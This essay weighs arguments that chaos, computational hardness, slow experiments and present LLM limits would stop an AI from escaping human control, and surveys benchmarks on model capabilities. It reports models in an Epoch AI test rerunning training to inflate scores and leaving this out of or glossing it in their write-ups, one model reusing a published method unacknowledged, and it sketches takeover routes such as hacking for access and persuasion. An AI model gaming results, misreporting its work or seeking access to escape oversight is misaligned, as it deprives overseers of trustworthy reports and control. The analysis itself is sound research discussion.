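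According to AI Impacts, parts of the brain can be chaotic, and errors in predicting them grow by a factor of about 2.7 in less than a second. At that rate, a brain scan a million times more precise would extend a forecast of those parts by less than 14 seconds. This makes it look implausible that an AI could manipulate a person by simulating them, trying thousands of sentences on the simulation and picking the one that works.

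The evidence is weaker for behaviour as a whole. Heninger and Johnson say it is unknown how much chaos in the brain affects what people do, and much of what we do is easy to predict. A manipulator also may not need to predict any particular person. If someone sends 1,000 fraudulent emails and each has an independent 1 percent chance of working, at least one will almost certainly succeed.

The essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would apply equally to humans, who still make plans that work in a chaotic world. Chaos would protect us from a cleverer planner only if we had already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, and hardly anyone expects science to stop. The essay adds that we can sometimes control a system we can't predict. For example, a double pendulum swings chaotically, but shaking it fast enough holds it upright.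 A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* made the related point that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

I think these replies succeed against anyone who hopes that chaos alone will keep us safe, but control has a cost.

In the doubling map, a controller can keep the error from building up by checking the number and nudging it back at every step, because it then has to correct only one doubling at a time. But it has to keep doing this. Similarly, people can influence the weather by seeding clouds only if they adjust their efforts every day. To steer a long chain of events, an AI would need continued access to information and ways to intervene, because it couldn't just make one remark and wait for the result. People might notice that access or cut it off.

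### Problems that are hard to compute

Some problems are hard even with perfect information. In 3-SAT, there are *n* yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each of which can be satisfied in three ways. The task is to find out whether any combination of choices satisfies every condition. Checking a proposed answer is quick, but 100 choices allow about 10³⁰ combinations, far too many to try one by one.

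NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of those it can also solve quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard. Most experts believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP are different, which would mean that no quick method for 3-SAT exists.

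NP-hardness limits less than people sometimes assume. It concerns exact answers to the worst cases as problems grow, so a particular instance may be easy. It also doesn't establish how slow the best method must be, as Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh explain in *Lower bounds based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis*.

An approximate answer is often good enough. Suppose a museum wants a camera at at least one end of every corridor, using as few cameras as possible. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard. But the museum can pick any corridor without a camera, put one at each end, and repeat until every corridor is covered. No two of the corridors it picks share an end, so even the best plan needs a separate camera for each of them. This method uses two for each, so it never uses more than twice the minimum.

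Approximation also has limits. *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. The conjecture implies that, unless P equals NP, no quick method can guarantee a result noticeably better than twice the minimum for every museum. But an AI trying to escape human control wouldn't need the best possible plan, just as a burglar doesn't need the best possible route through the museum.

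### The refutation of October 2026

For more precise limits, researchers relied on stronger assumptions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that for some constant *c* above zero, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. A "strong" version made a similar claim about more general problems. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow admitted that nobody could be certain of the strong version and other assumptions like it, but thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove them soon.

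On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The new method takes roughly 2^(n log log n / √log n) steps, ignoring constants, and for large enough *n* the exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of *n*. The result also refutes the strong version of the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found its own algorithm ten days earlier with no human input.

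Two other widely believed assumptions were disproved the same month. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, had believed all three, as well as the Unique Games Conjecture. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), he scored himself one out of four.

None of this made computers noticeably better at solving real problems. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. For 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, the exponent in the running time fell from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2 percent of the steps, even if the new method has no extra overhead. Fortnow adds that the 3-SAT result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman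 problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities.

The refutation still shows the risk of basing a safety argument on unproved hardness. In September 2026, it seemed sound to argue that no AI could do something because it would require solving 3-SAT in subexponential time. By November, the premise of that argument had been refuted. A safety argument that assumes P and NP differ has a stronger basis, but P versus NP remains open.

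Even a proof that P does not equal NP might not protect us much from an advanced AI. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that we are running out of real-world problems that we would still need P to equal NP to solve, and he names breaking codes as the exception. An AI that couldn't break a code might still find a flaw in the software that uses it, or trick someone into handing over the key.

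### Waiting for results

Pinker's point that a system can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting matters most where experiments are slow. For example, Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, but is still testing it in patients. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had given the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval.

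The phase III trial of rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis will recruit 320 people at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026). Its main measure is the decline over that period in patients' forced vital capacity, the amount of air they can blow out after a deep breath. Neither a more intelligent designer nor a larger number of patients can shorten the year needed to observe that decline.

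Suppose a drug takes two years to design and four to test. If AI made design a thousand times faster, the design would take less than a day, but the project would still take four years. Better judgement could save more time by avoiding trials of drugs that would fail, though the successful trial would take as long as before.

This is a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's claim that a system with high enough cognitive powers would easily gain overwhelming capabilities, at least where gaining them depends on slow experiments. Soares might answer that most of the difficulty with nanomachines is in the thinking, but someone would have to show that calculation can replace the experiments.

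The drug example has limits too. Part of the delay comes from regulators requiring evidence that a drug is safe and effective, and a system acting to cause harm would not apply for approval. In computing, an experiment may take only seconds. When a program tries to break into a copy of another program, the result is clear almost at once.

### Capability and power

Even a system that could predict, calculate and experiment well might not be able to change the world around it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that AI is a technology like electricity or the internet, which can transform society without being a separate species. They call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery concepts" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025) and divide intelligence into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change its environment.

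Narayanan and Kapoor think that people and institutions control whether greater capability gives an AI system more power, because they can decide what it may access, monitor it, and require a person's approval for important actions. They say that those who fear superintelligence assume a more capable system will automatically be more powerful. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor cited the continuing demand for radiologists as an example of how AI's effects depend on much more than technical capability.

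Distinguishing skill from control improves the generic risk argument, which has to explain how a system gets from one to the other. The distinction works less well for skills that are themselves ways of getting power. A system that is very good at chemistry still needs a laboratory, but one that is very good at breaking into computers can give itself access. Persuasion can also be a way to gain access. Institutions can limit both only if they are better at protecting access than the system is at getting it.

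### Grace's objection

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts doubts that greater intelligence would give AI a decisive advantage. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is more powerful because his society has accumulated knowledge and tools for thousands of years, and because he can coordinate with millions of other people.

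We shouldn't expect a system slightly cleverer than one person to match a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. Grace also points out that elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them, and that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence.

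Alice lives in the Stone Age, whereas developers train AI systems on much of what humanity has written, so the comparison with her is less reassuring than it first looks. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing that knowledge and at coordinating. Her stronger point is that Bob also has legal rights, money and other people's trust, which society can refuse to give to an AI.

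The income figures are weak evidence about superintelligence because they compare people who are fairly close in ability and live under the same laws. Grace anticipates part of this objection, arguing that human abilities vary widely and that the gap between the best and worst chess players is about 2,000 rating points. But under the standard rating formula, a lead of only 400 points gives an expected score of 91 percent. Superior thinking is decisive in chess because both players start with the same pieces, and a grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a much weaker player.

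Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she didn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely. She also wrote that she knew of no theoretical reason why greater intelligence should win out over other advantages in the long run.

### An advantage over opponents

There is such a reason, but it works only under certain conditions. Suppose two players bet one chip per round until one of them has all the chips, and the cleverer player wins 52 percent of the rounds. If she has *a* chips out of a total of *N*, her chance of winning everything is

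(1 − rᵃ) / (1 − rᴺ), where r = 0.48 / 0.52.

A player with a small advantage wins 98 percent of the time when both players start with 50 chips. If she starts with 10 chips against 90, she still wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent in a fair game. A small advantage, far short of omniscience, can therefore overcome a large difference in resources.

But the advantage has to last for many rounds, and the other player has to keep playing. If people would shut an AI down after its first failed attempt to gain power, it is like a player with a single chip, who wins everything only 8 percent of the time. People can also change the rules when they start to lose.

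The best reply to the argument from limits is that a system trying to take control only needs to be better than its opponents at the tasks that affect who wins. It doesn't need to forecast the weather a month ahead or solve every case of 3-SAT, since its opponents can't do those things either. But the tasks that affect who wins have to leave room for improvement above the human level.

Some tasks leave almost no room for greater intelligence to help. Nobody can beat a careful player at tic-tac-toe. Grace's example of a nearly perfect tool is the fork, which is already about 95 percent as good as it could be. Pinball also leaves little room, but because the game is too unpredictable for anyone to plan more than a few bounces ahead.

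Human performance leaves much more room for improvement on tasks where thinking time is the main constraint, or where people use inefficient methods, such as multiplying large numbers in their heads. Mathematics turned out to be such a task. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems, although its AI had solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it was given. Grace had described how this could happen. If the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but none of difficulty 10, the first AI to solve a 10 is only slightly better than they are, yet it has surpassed all of humanity at that task.

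AI could also become much better than unaided people at finding flaws in software, since a computer can quickly check whether an attack works. Its advantage over people who have equally good AI may be much smaller, because they can use that AI to find and repair the same flaws first. Grace makes a similar point about law, where brilliant virtual prosecutors might face equally brilliant virtual defence lawyers, leaving things as they were.

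Long-term strategy is harder to judge. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that intelligence helps less with long-term goals, because detailed prediction becomes impossible and everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They concluded that people using narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts doubts this, because finding good rules of thumb is difficult and leaders may owe their positions to other qualities, such as charisma. The Swedish figures compare people with one another, so they can't show how much better a machine could be at running a company or a country.

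## Which limits of language models have lasted

The argument from present limits starts with the claims that language models lack some ability (L1) and that they will continue to lack it (L2). Critics have been naming such abilities for years, so we can check the early claims against what later models did.

A failed test can have several causes, and most of them give L2 little support. In January 2020 Gary Marcus gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the opening "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", and the model continued with "Spanish". Marcus counted this as a mistake because most people from Trenton, New Jersey, speak English. But Americans rarely tell each other that they speak fluent English, so "Spanish" is a sensible guess. In *My Bet* (2022), Alexander reworded the prompt to ask for such a person's first language, and a later model answered "English". The original failure was a shortfall on a test,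 caused partly by the test's wording.

Some limits are failures of reliability, where the model can do a task but doesn't do it every time. Other limits come from the training method. A larger model trained the same way would share them, though a new method might remove them. A limit in principle would hold for every language model, whatever its size or training. Establishing one takes a proof, because no number of failed tests can rule out a later success.

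For L2, a limit has lasted only if successive generations of models have failed the same test without anyone raising the standard for passing. This is hard to check because once a test's questions and answers are on the internet, developers may train the next model on them, deliberately or not. Testers therefore have to keep their questions private or write new ones of the same difficulty.

### Trophies, keys and Mabel

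Marcus's Trenton prompt was one of a set meant to show that GPT-2 didn't understand what it wrote. In another, somebody put two trophies on a table and added a third, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. Alexander tested an advanced version of GPT-3 on nine of the prompts GPT-2 had failed. He also included similar examples of his own, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's. GPT-3 got between five and seven of the nine right, depending on how strictly one marks them.

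By then Marcus had co-written a second set of prompts, which the original GPT-3 had failed. One described somebody with a bad cold adding a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinking it, and GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead." The advanced version scored 4.5 out of 6 on these. In March 2023 GPT-4 answered all 15 prompts correctly, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023).

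Some readers of that post suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on Marcus's examples, which were famous by then. One reply was that web pages about the examples mostly contained GPT-3's wrong answers, so training on them wouldn't obviously teach a model the right ones. Somebody also reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. That was a small check, but language models have long been able to count three trophies.

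In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus fairly objected that Alexander had attributed words like "prove" to him that he had not used. One of his defenders argued that he meant whole classes of problems, such as physical and social reasoning, and that models would keep failing at those even after they passed particular examples. Another reader replied that it should then be possible to build a benchmark on which models consistently struggle over the years. It is right to ask anyone who asserts L2 for such a benchmark.

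The charge that critics "move the goalposts" is only partly fair. If someone claims that a model is as flexible as a person, one important failure refutes the claim, even if earlier models failed at something else. But when each failure disappears and critics find a different one, the new failure supports L1 but not L2.

Alexander and a reader called Vitor avoided the problem by agreeing on a standard in advance. Vitor thought that image generators got confused about who was holding what because they had no internal model of the world, and that fixing this might require solving the whole of AI. In 2022 they bet on whether an image generator could correctly draw a few fixed prompts within three years. One prompt was a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's beak. Alexander won in 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

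Pinker's record is more mixed than his critics suggest. In a June 2022 exchange on Aaronson's blog, he doubted that each new GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before ("Perhaps, though I doubt it"), because he thought the models lacked a model of the world. GPT-4 avoided those blunders nine months later. He also said that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief except to show how well it could imitate one, but people soon used its successors for both.

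In February 2023 Pinker told ChatGPT that a woman called Mabel was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., and asked whether she was alive at noon. It replied that nobody had specified this. Pinker had opened his introductory psychology course for 25 years with examples of common sense that the best AI lacked, and he had been afraid that ChatGPT would make that part of the lecture obsolete. The Mabel example let him keep it for one more year, but later models answer the question correctly.

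Alexander accuses Pinker of having believed at each stage that AI was unlikely to get any more intelligent, and quotes him as saying "I doubt it will improve exponentially". The full sentence, from Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), continues "but it will improve". Pinker also predicted that human feedback would make blunders rarer but never eliminate them, and that prediction has held up well so far. His doubt about exponential improvement has not held up, at least for the length of task that AI agents can complete, which has kept doubling.

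### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

Professional forecasters also underestimated progress in mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which the world's best school pupils have nine hours to solve six problems. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, put the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at 2.3 percent. As Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, this happened in July 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems.

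The forecasters' experience did little to keep them from underestimating language models in an area where the models were about to improve quickly. One surprise doesn't show that they were careless, since someone who gives 100 unrelated events a 2.3 percent chance each should expect about two of them to happen.

School contests soon became too easy to be informative. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams, a self-described sceptic about imminent superintelligence, thinks the proof may be the most important advance in the subject in a century. Since nobody had a proof before, it can't have been in the training data, so any version of L1 that says language models can only repeat what people have already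 written is now false.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known attempt to find a lasting limit in models that reason step by step came from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues tested several such models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging piles of blocks. A simulator checked every move.

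On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but past a certain size both kinds failed every time. Two findings seemed especially damaging. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models started failing every time, these models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room to write more. They also did no better when given the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi and asked only to carry it out.

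Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. He pointed out that the river puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three have no solution, yet the scoring counted every attempt at them as a failure. He also argued that long solutions to the Tower of Hanoi didn't fit in the models' maximum output, and reported that models could write a short program that solved it for 15 discs. Lawsen later explained that the reply had begun as a joke and contained errors, but the point about the river puzzles is correct.

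His point about output length explains less. The models could produce about 64,000 tokens, the word fragments they read and write. If a move takes about seven tokens, the 16,383 moves for 14 discs would not fit. But the 1,023 moves for ten discs need only about 7,000 tokens, and the models were already failing at that size.

Simple unreliability can explain much of the collapse. Suppose a model makes one mistake per thousand moves and never notices. It will solve the five-disc puzzle 97 percent of the time, the ten-disc puzzle 36 percent and the twelve-disc puzzle less than 2 percent. On a graph, that looks like a sudden loss of the ability to reason, although the chance of a mistake on each move stays the same. A constant error rate doesn't explain the paper's most interesting finding, that the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

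Later experiments support this reading. For *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran two of the puzzles. The models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, but they easily solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs once the researchers left out the impossible ones. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues split the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi into single moves, gave each move to fresh copies of a small language model, and let the copies vote. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

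So the Tower of Hanoi did not reveal a lasting limit on what a system built from language models can do. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so they tested whether the system could carry out a plan, not whether a model could have devised one.

### Paid work

Puzzles and one-sentence prompts are a poor guide to whether AI can do a job. For the Remote Labor Index, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected 240 real freelance projects, including animation, architecture and game design. The median project had taken a human professional about 11.5 hours. Evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects.

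At the time, this was strong evidence for L1. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 still failed at more than half of the projects, but a critic can hardly cite this shortfall as a lasting limit.

Models did less well in a smaller test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. An index built from benchmark scores can evidently overstate how useful a model would be for office work.

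### Inventing a training method

The most important candidate for a lasting limit is original research, especially research on AI itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether a model can discover something that human researchers recently discovered. Epoch AI picked a training technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then gave two models that had never seen the paper on this technique 3,000 hours of chip time each, cut them off from the internet, and told them to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one.

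On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training, and its gain was only 15 percent of the human method's when Epoch AI compared the two at equal running times. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably read the human paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding the paper's method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the paper's score. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as well as having them.

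This is good evidence for L1 in October 2026. It is weak evidence for L2, since it covers one technique and the next models had already learned the answer. Nobody can give the same test to successive generations of models, so Epoch AI plans to repeat the procedure with other discoveries. The comparison is also unfavorable to the models, because Epoch AI chose a human method that worked, and most human teams with the same budget would probably not have invented it either.

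*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. They did all the engineering without human help, but the original papers' authors graded the results and rejected both. Two papers are a tiny sample, and people who have spent months on a question may judge a different answer harshly. Still, these graders knew the questions far better than an ordinary reviewer would, and this kind of test covers work that most others leave out. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that benchmarks of AI research mostly use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

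### Judging research proposals

If models are bad at research partly because they have poor judgement, they should also be bad at evaluating other people's ideas. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60 percent of the time. The researchers estimated that people would agree with that choice 77 percent of the time, so even a model with excellent judgement shouldn't be expected to reach 100 percent.

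When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. This is the closest recent match to the benchmark Marcus's critics asked for, because the new generation failed the same questions while doing better at almost everything else.

But 92 pairs is not many. Tossing a coin for each pair would match the experts on at least 55 of them (60 percent) about 4 percent of the time. If a researcher tests several models and reports the best, a score of 60 percent may be partly luck. A score slightly below 50 percent may also be bad luck. The gap between models and people, however, is too large to be due to chance. It is unclear whether the newer models were worse than the older ones, and three months is a short time for a limit to have lasted.

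### False statements

Every generation of language models so far has stated falsehoods with confidence. In early 2023, ChatGPT told Pinker that the United States had had four female presidents, including Luci Baines Johnson. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues, gives the clearest explanation of why this persists.

Part of the problem arises in pre-training. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only from text that states it. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the base model can be expected to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A larger network doesn't help, because the limit comes from the data.

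The rest comes from how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses therefore never loses by it, and training for high scores rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering is worth

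p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points on average, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, for example, a mistake costs three points, and a model that is 60 percent sure loses 0.6 points on average by answering.

Guessing can greatly increase a language model's errors. On a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and almost never declined to answer. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent of the time and got only 26 percent wrong. It also got slightly fewer right, 22 percent, so it ranks below o4-mini when the two are judged by accuracy alone.

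In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis published AA-Omniscience, a 6,000-question test that deducts a point for each wrong answer but none for declining to answer. Only three of the models in the original comparison scored above zero, meaning the rest gave more wrong answers than right ones. The questions were hard, so the scores don't show how often models are wrong in everyday use.

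Some researchers have claimed that language models cannot avoid hallucination even in principle. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that for any list of language models that a computer could generate, there is a computable set of correct answers that every model on the list gets wrong infinitely often. The proof goes through the models and chooses correct answers that differ from theirs. The theorem is correct, but it concerns answers chosen to contradict the models, and it would apply equally to people if brains are computers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of facts could avoid all false statements by answering "I don't know" to everything else.

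Language models therefore still make false statements, but this is a limit of the training method. The newest examples are also less like ignorance, because better knowledge of facts would not have prevented them. Both models in Epoch AI's test of invention repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up.

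### Learning after release

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so it doesn't learn on the job the way a new employee does over the first few months. Anything it learns in use has to go into its notes or the text it is currently processing. Many critics regard this as the technology's deepest limit.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether models improve with practice at a board game about exploring a wilderness. Models play repeatedly and take notes between attempts. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and because it is played almost entirely with cards and so requires very little spatial reasoning. In July 2026 the leading models showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and scored far below expert humans, according to Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*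 (2026).

In October, GPT-6 Astra reached a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, and Epoch AI banned the card. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 then improved substantially over ten playthroughs, the first models to do so. The ban can't explain this improvement, because it made the game harder. A limit that looked fundamental in July had largely disappeared from this test within months, although the models' weights remained fixed.

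Learning a card game from notes is much easier than learning a profession. Notes grow long, and a skill such as judging whether a colleague is bluffing may be hard to write down. But the claim that models can't learn after release now has to be narrowed to a claim about how much they can learn and for how long, which is harder to defend as a permanent limit.

### A theorem about learning

None of these tests could establish L2 for all time, so some critics have tried to prove it. The most ambitious attempt is *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues. It describes an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave and can use any machine-learning method, as long as she doesn't take an astronomical amount of time.

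Her data come from a distribution D of situations and the behaviours that people show in them. She has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε

Here *s* is a situation drawn from D, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of human-like behaviours in that situation. The first term on the right is the success rate of picking behaviours at random, and ε is a small margin that mustn't shrink too fast as situations become more complicated. So the program only has to do slightly better than chance.

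Van Rooij and colleagues prove that even this is intractable. They start from a result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara, which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish data that some short program fits perfectly from data on which no short program does noticeably better than chance. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the data and check whether the resulting program beat chance, which would tell her which kind of data she had. Her method would then give a fast randomized algorithm for every problem in NP, and hardly any expert believes that such an algorithm exists.

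The proof therefore depends on an unproved assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Several related assumptions were disproved in October 2026, but this one has not been, and the argument has a weaker point elsewhere.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy identified the main problem with the theorem. The theorem is about a method that works for every possible distribution D, including ones designed to be as hard as possible, but Dr Ingenia needs a method that works only for the distribution of actual human behaviour. That narrower task may be tractable even if the general one is not.

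The proof uses no facts about people. With "correct labels for spam" in place of "human-like behaviour", the same reasoning shows that no method can learn to recognise spam even slightly better than chance for every conceivable kind of email. Spam filters work anyway because real spam has patterns that are easy to learn. To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases. Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to this, the need for a precise definition of "human-like" and the need to account for the fact that any particular learning system is better suited to some patterns than to others.

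If the assumption about NP is true, the theorem shows that data and computing power cannot teach a machine everything, though some enthusiasts write as if they could. It does not settle whether a machine can learn human abilities.

### The argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion by another route in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). Their argument can be put in four steps:

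1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system.
2. Software can only run mathematical models.
3. Nobody can make a mathematical model of such a system that is good enough to reproduce its behaviour in a computer.
4. So no software can match human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish complex systems from merely complicated ones. The parts of a complex system and the ways they interact change over time, and the system depends on its surroundings and history and never settles into a steady state. Landgrebe and Smith put particular weight on the claim that such systems are not ergodic, which means roughly that the statistics of their past don't describe their future. People can give a word a new meaning halfway through a conversation, so a thousand past conversations don't reveal the next one the way a thousand throws of a die reveal the odds of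 the next throw. Machine learning finds patterns in past data, so they conclude that it can't work for complex systems.

Even if the third step is true, the conclusion needs a further premise, that a machine can match human intelligence only by modelling the system that produces it. Pinker, though skeptical of talk about superintelligence, rejected this premise in his 2022 exchange with Aaronson. He compared AI to airplanes and observed that an artificial system can equal or surpass a natural one while working differently.

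Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics is a closed world with fixed rules, while their argument is about open situations such as conversation. Their book, published a few months before ChatGPT came out, devotes a chapter to why machines will not master human language. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a particular persona, the judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Five minutes is short, and fooling a judge is not the same as mastering a language, but a machine that couldn't cope with open conversation should have done much worse.

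The premise about the statistics of the past fails because the details of a conversation may be new while the ways people produce them stay much the same. If two people invent a nickname for a colleague, no training data can contain it. But people invent and reuse nicknames all the time, and a language model can learn that habit and apply it to a name that first appeared a minute earlier. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that some human abilities have no such stable patterns at all. Inventing a new training method may come closer to lacking them than chatting does. That would fit Epoch AI's results, but so would the simpler explanation that the models of 2026 weren't yet good enough.

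## Whether a limit of language models is a limit of future AI

Even if the critics are right that language models will never learn to do original research or judge which ideas are worth pursuing, people could still lose control of some other kind of AI that can. The argument from present limits therefore depends on L3, the premise that no other kind of system will gain these abilities in the period that matters.

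Newport wrote that we have no idea how to create superintelligent machines and are "many, many key technical innovations away" from them. He doesn't name the innovations, so nobody can check how many are left. In the same post, he notes that AI is broader than LLMs, since the systems that beat people at games, study proteins and drive cars have very little to do with LLMs. He says this to reassure people that slowing down OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't stop progress in AI. But if he is right, a ceiling on LLMs wouldn't stop it either, which counts against L3.

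Marcus and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), also think that AI needs new methods. According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning but not from LLMs, while Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. Someone could hold either view about how AGI will arrive and still expect it in ten years.

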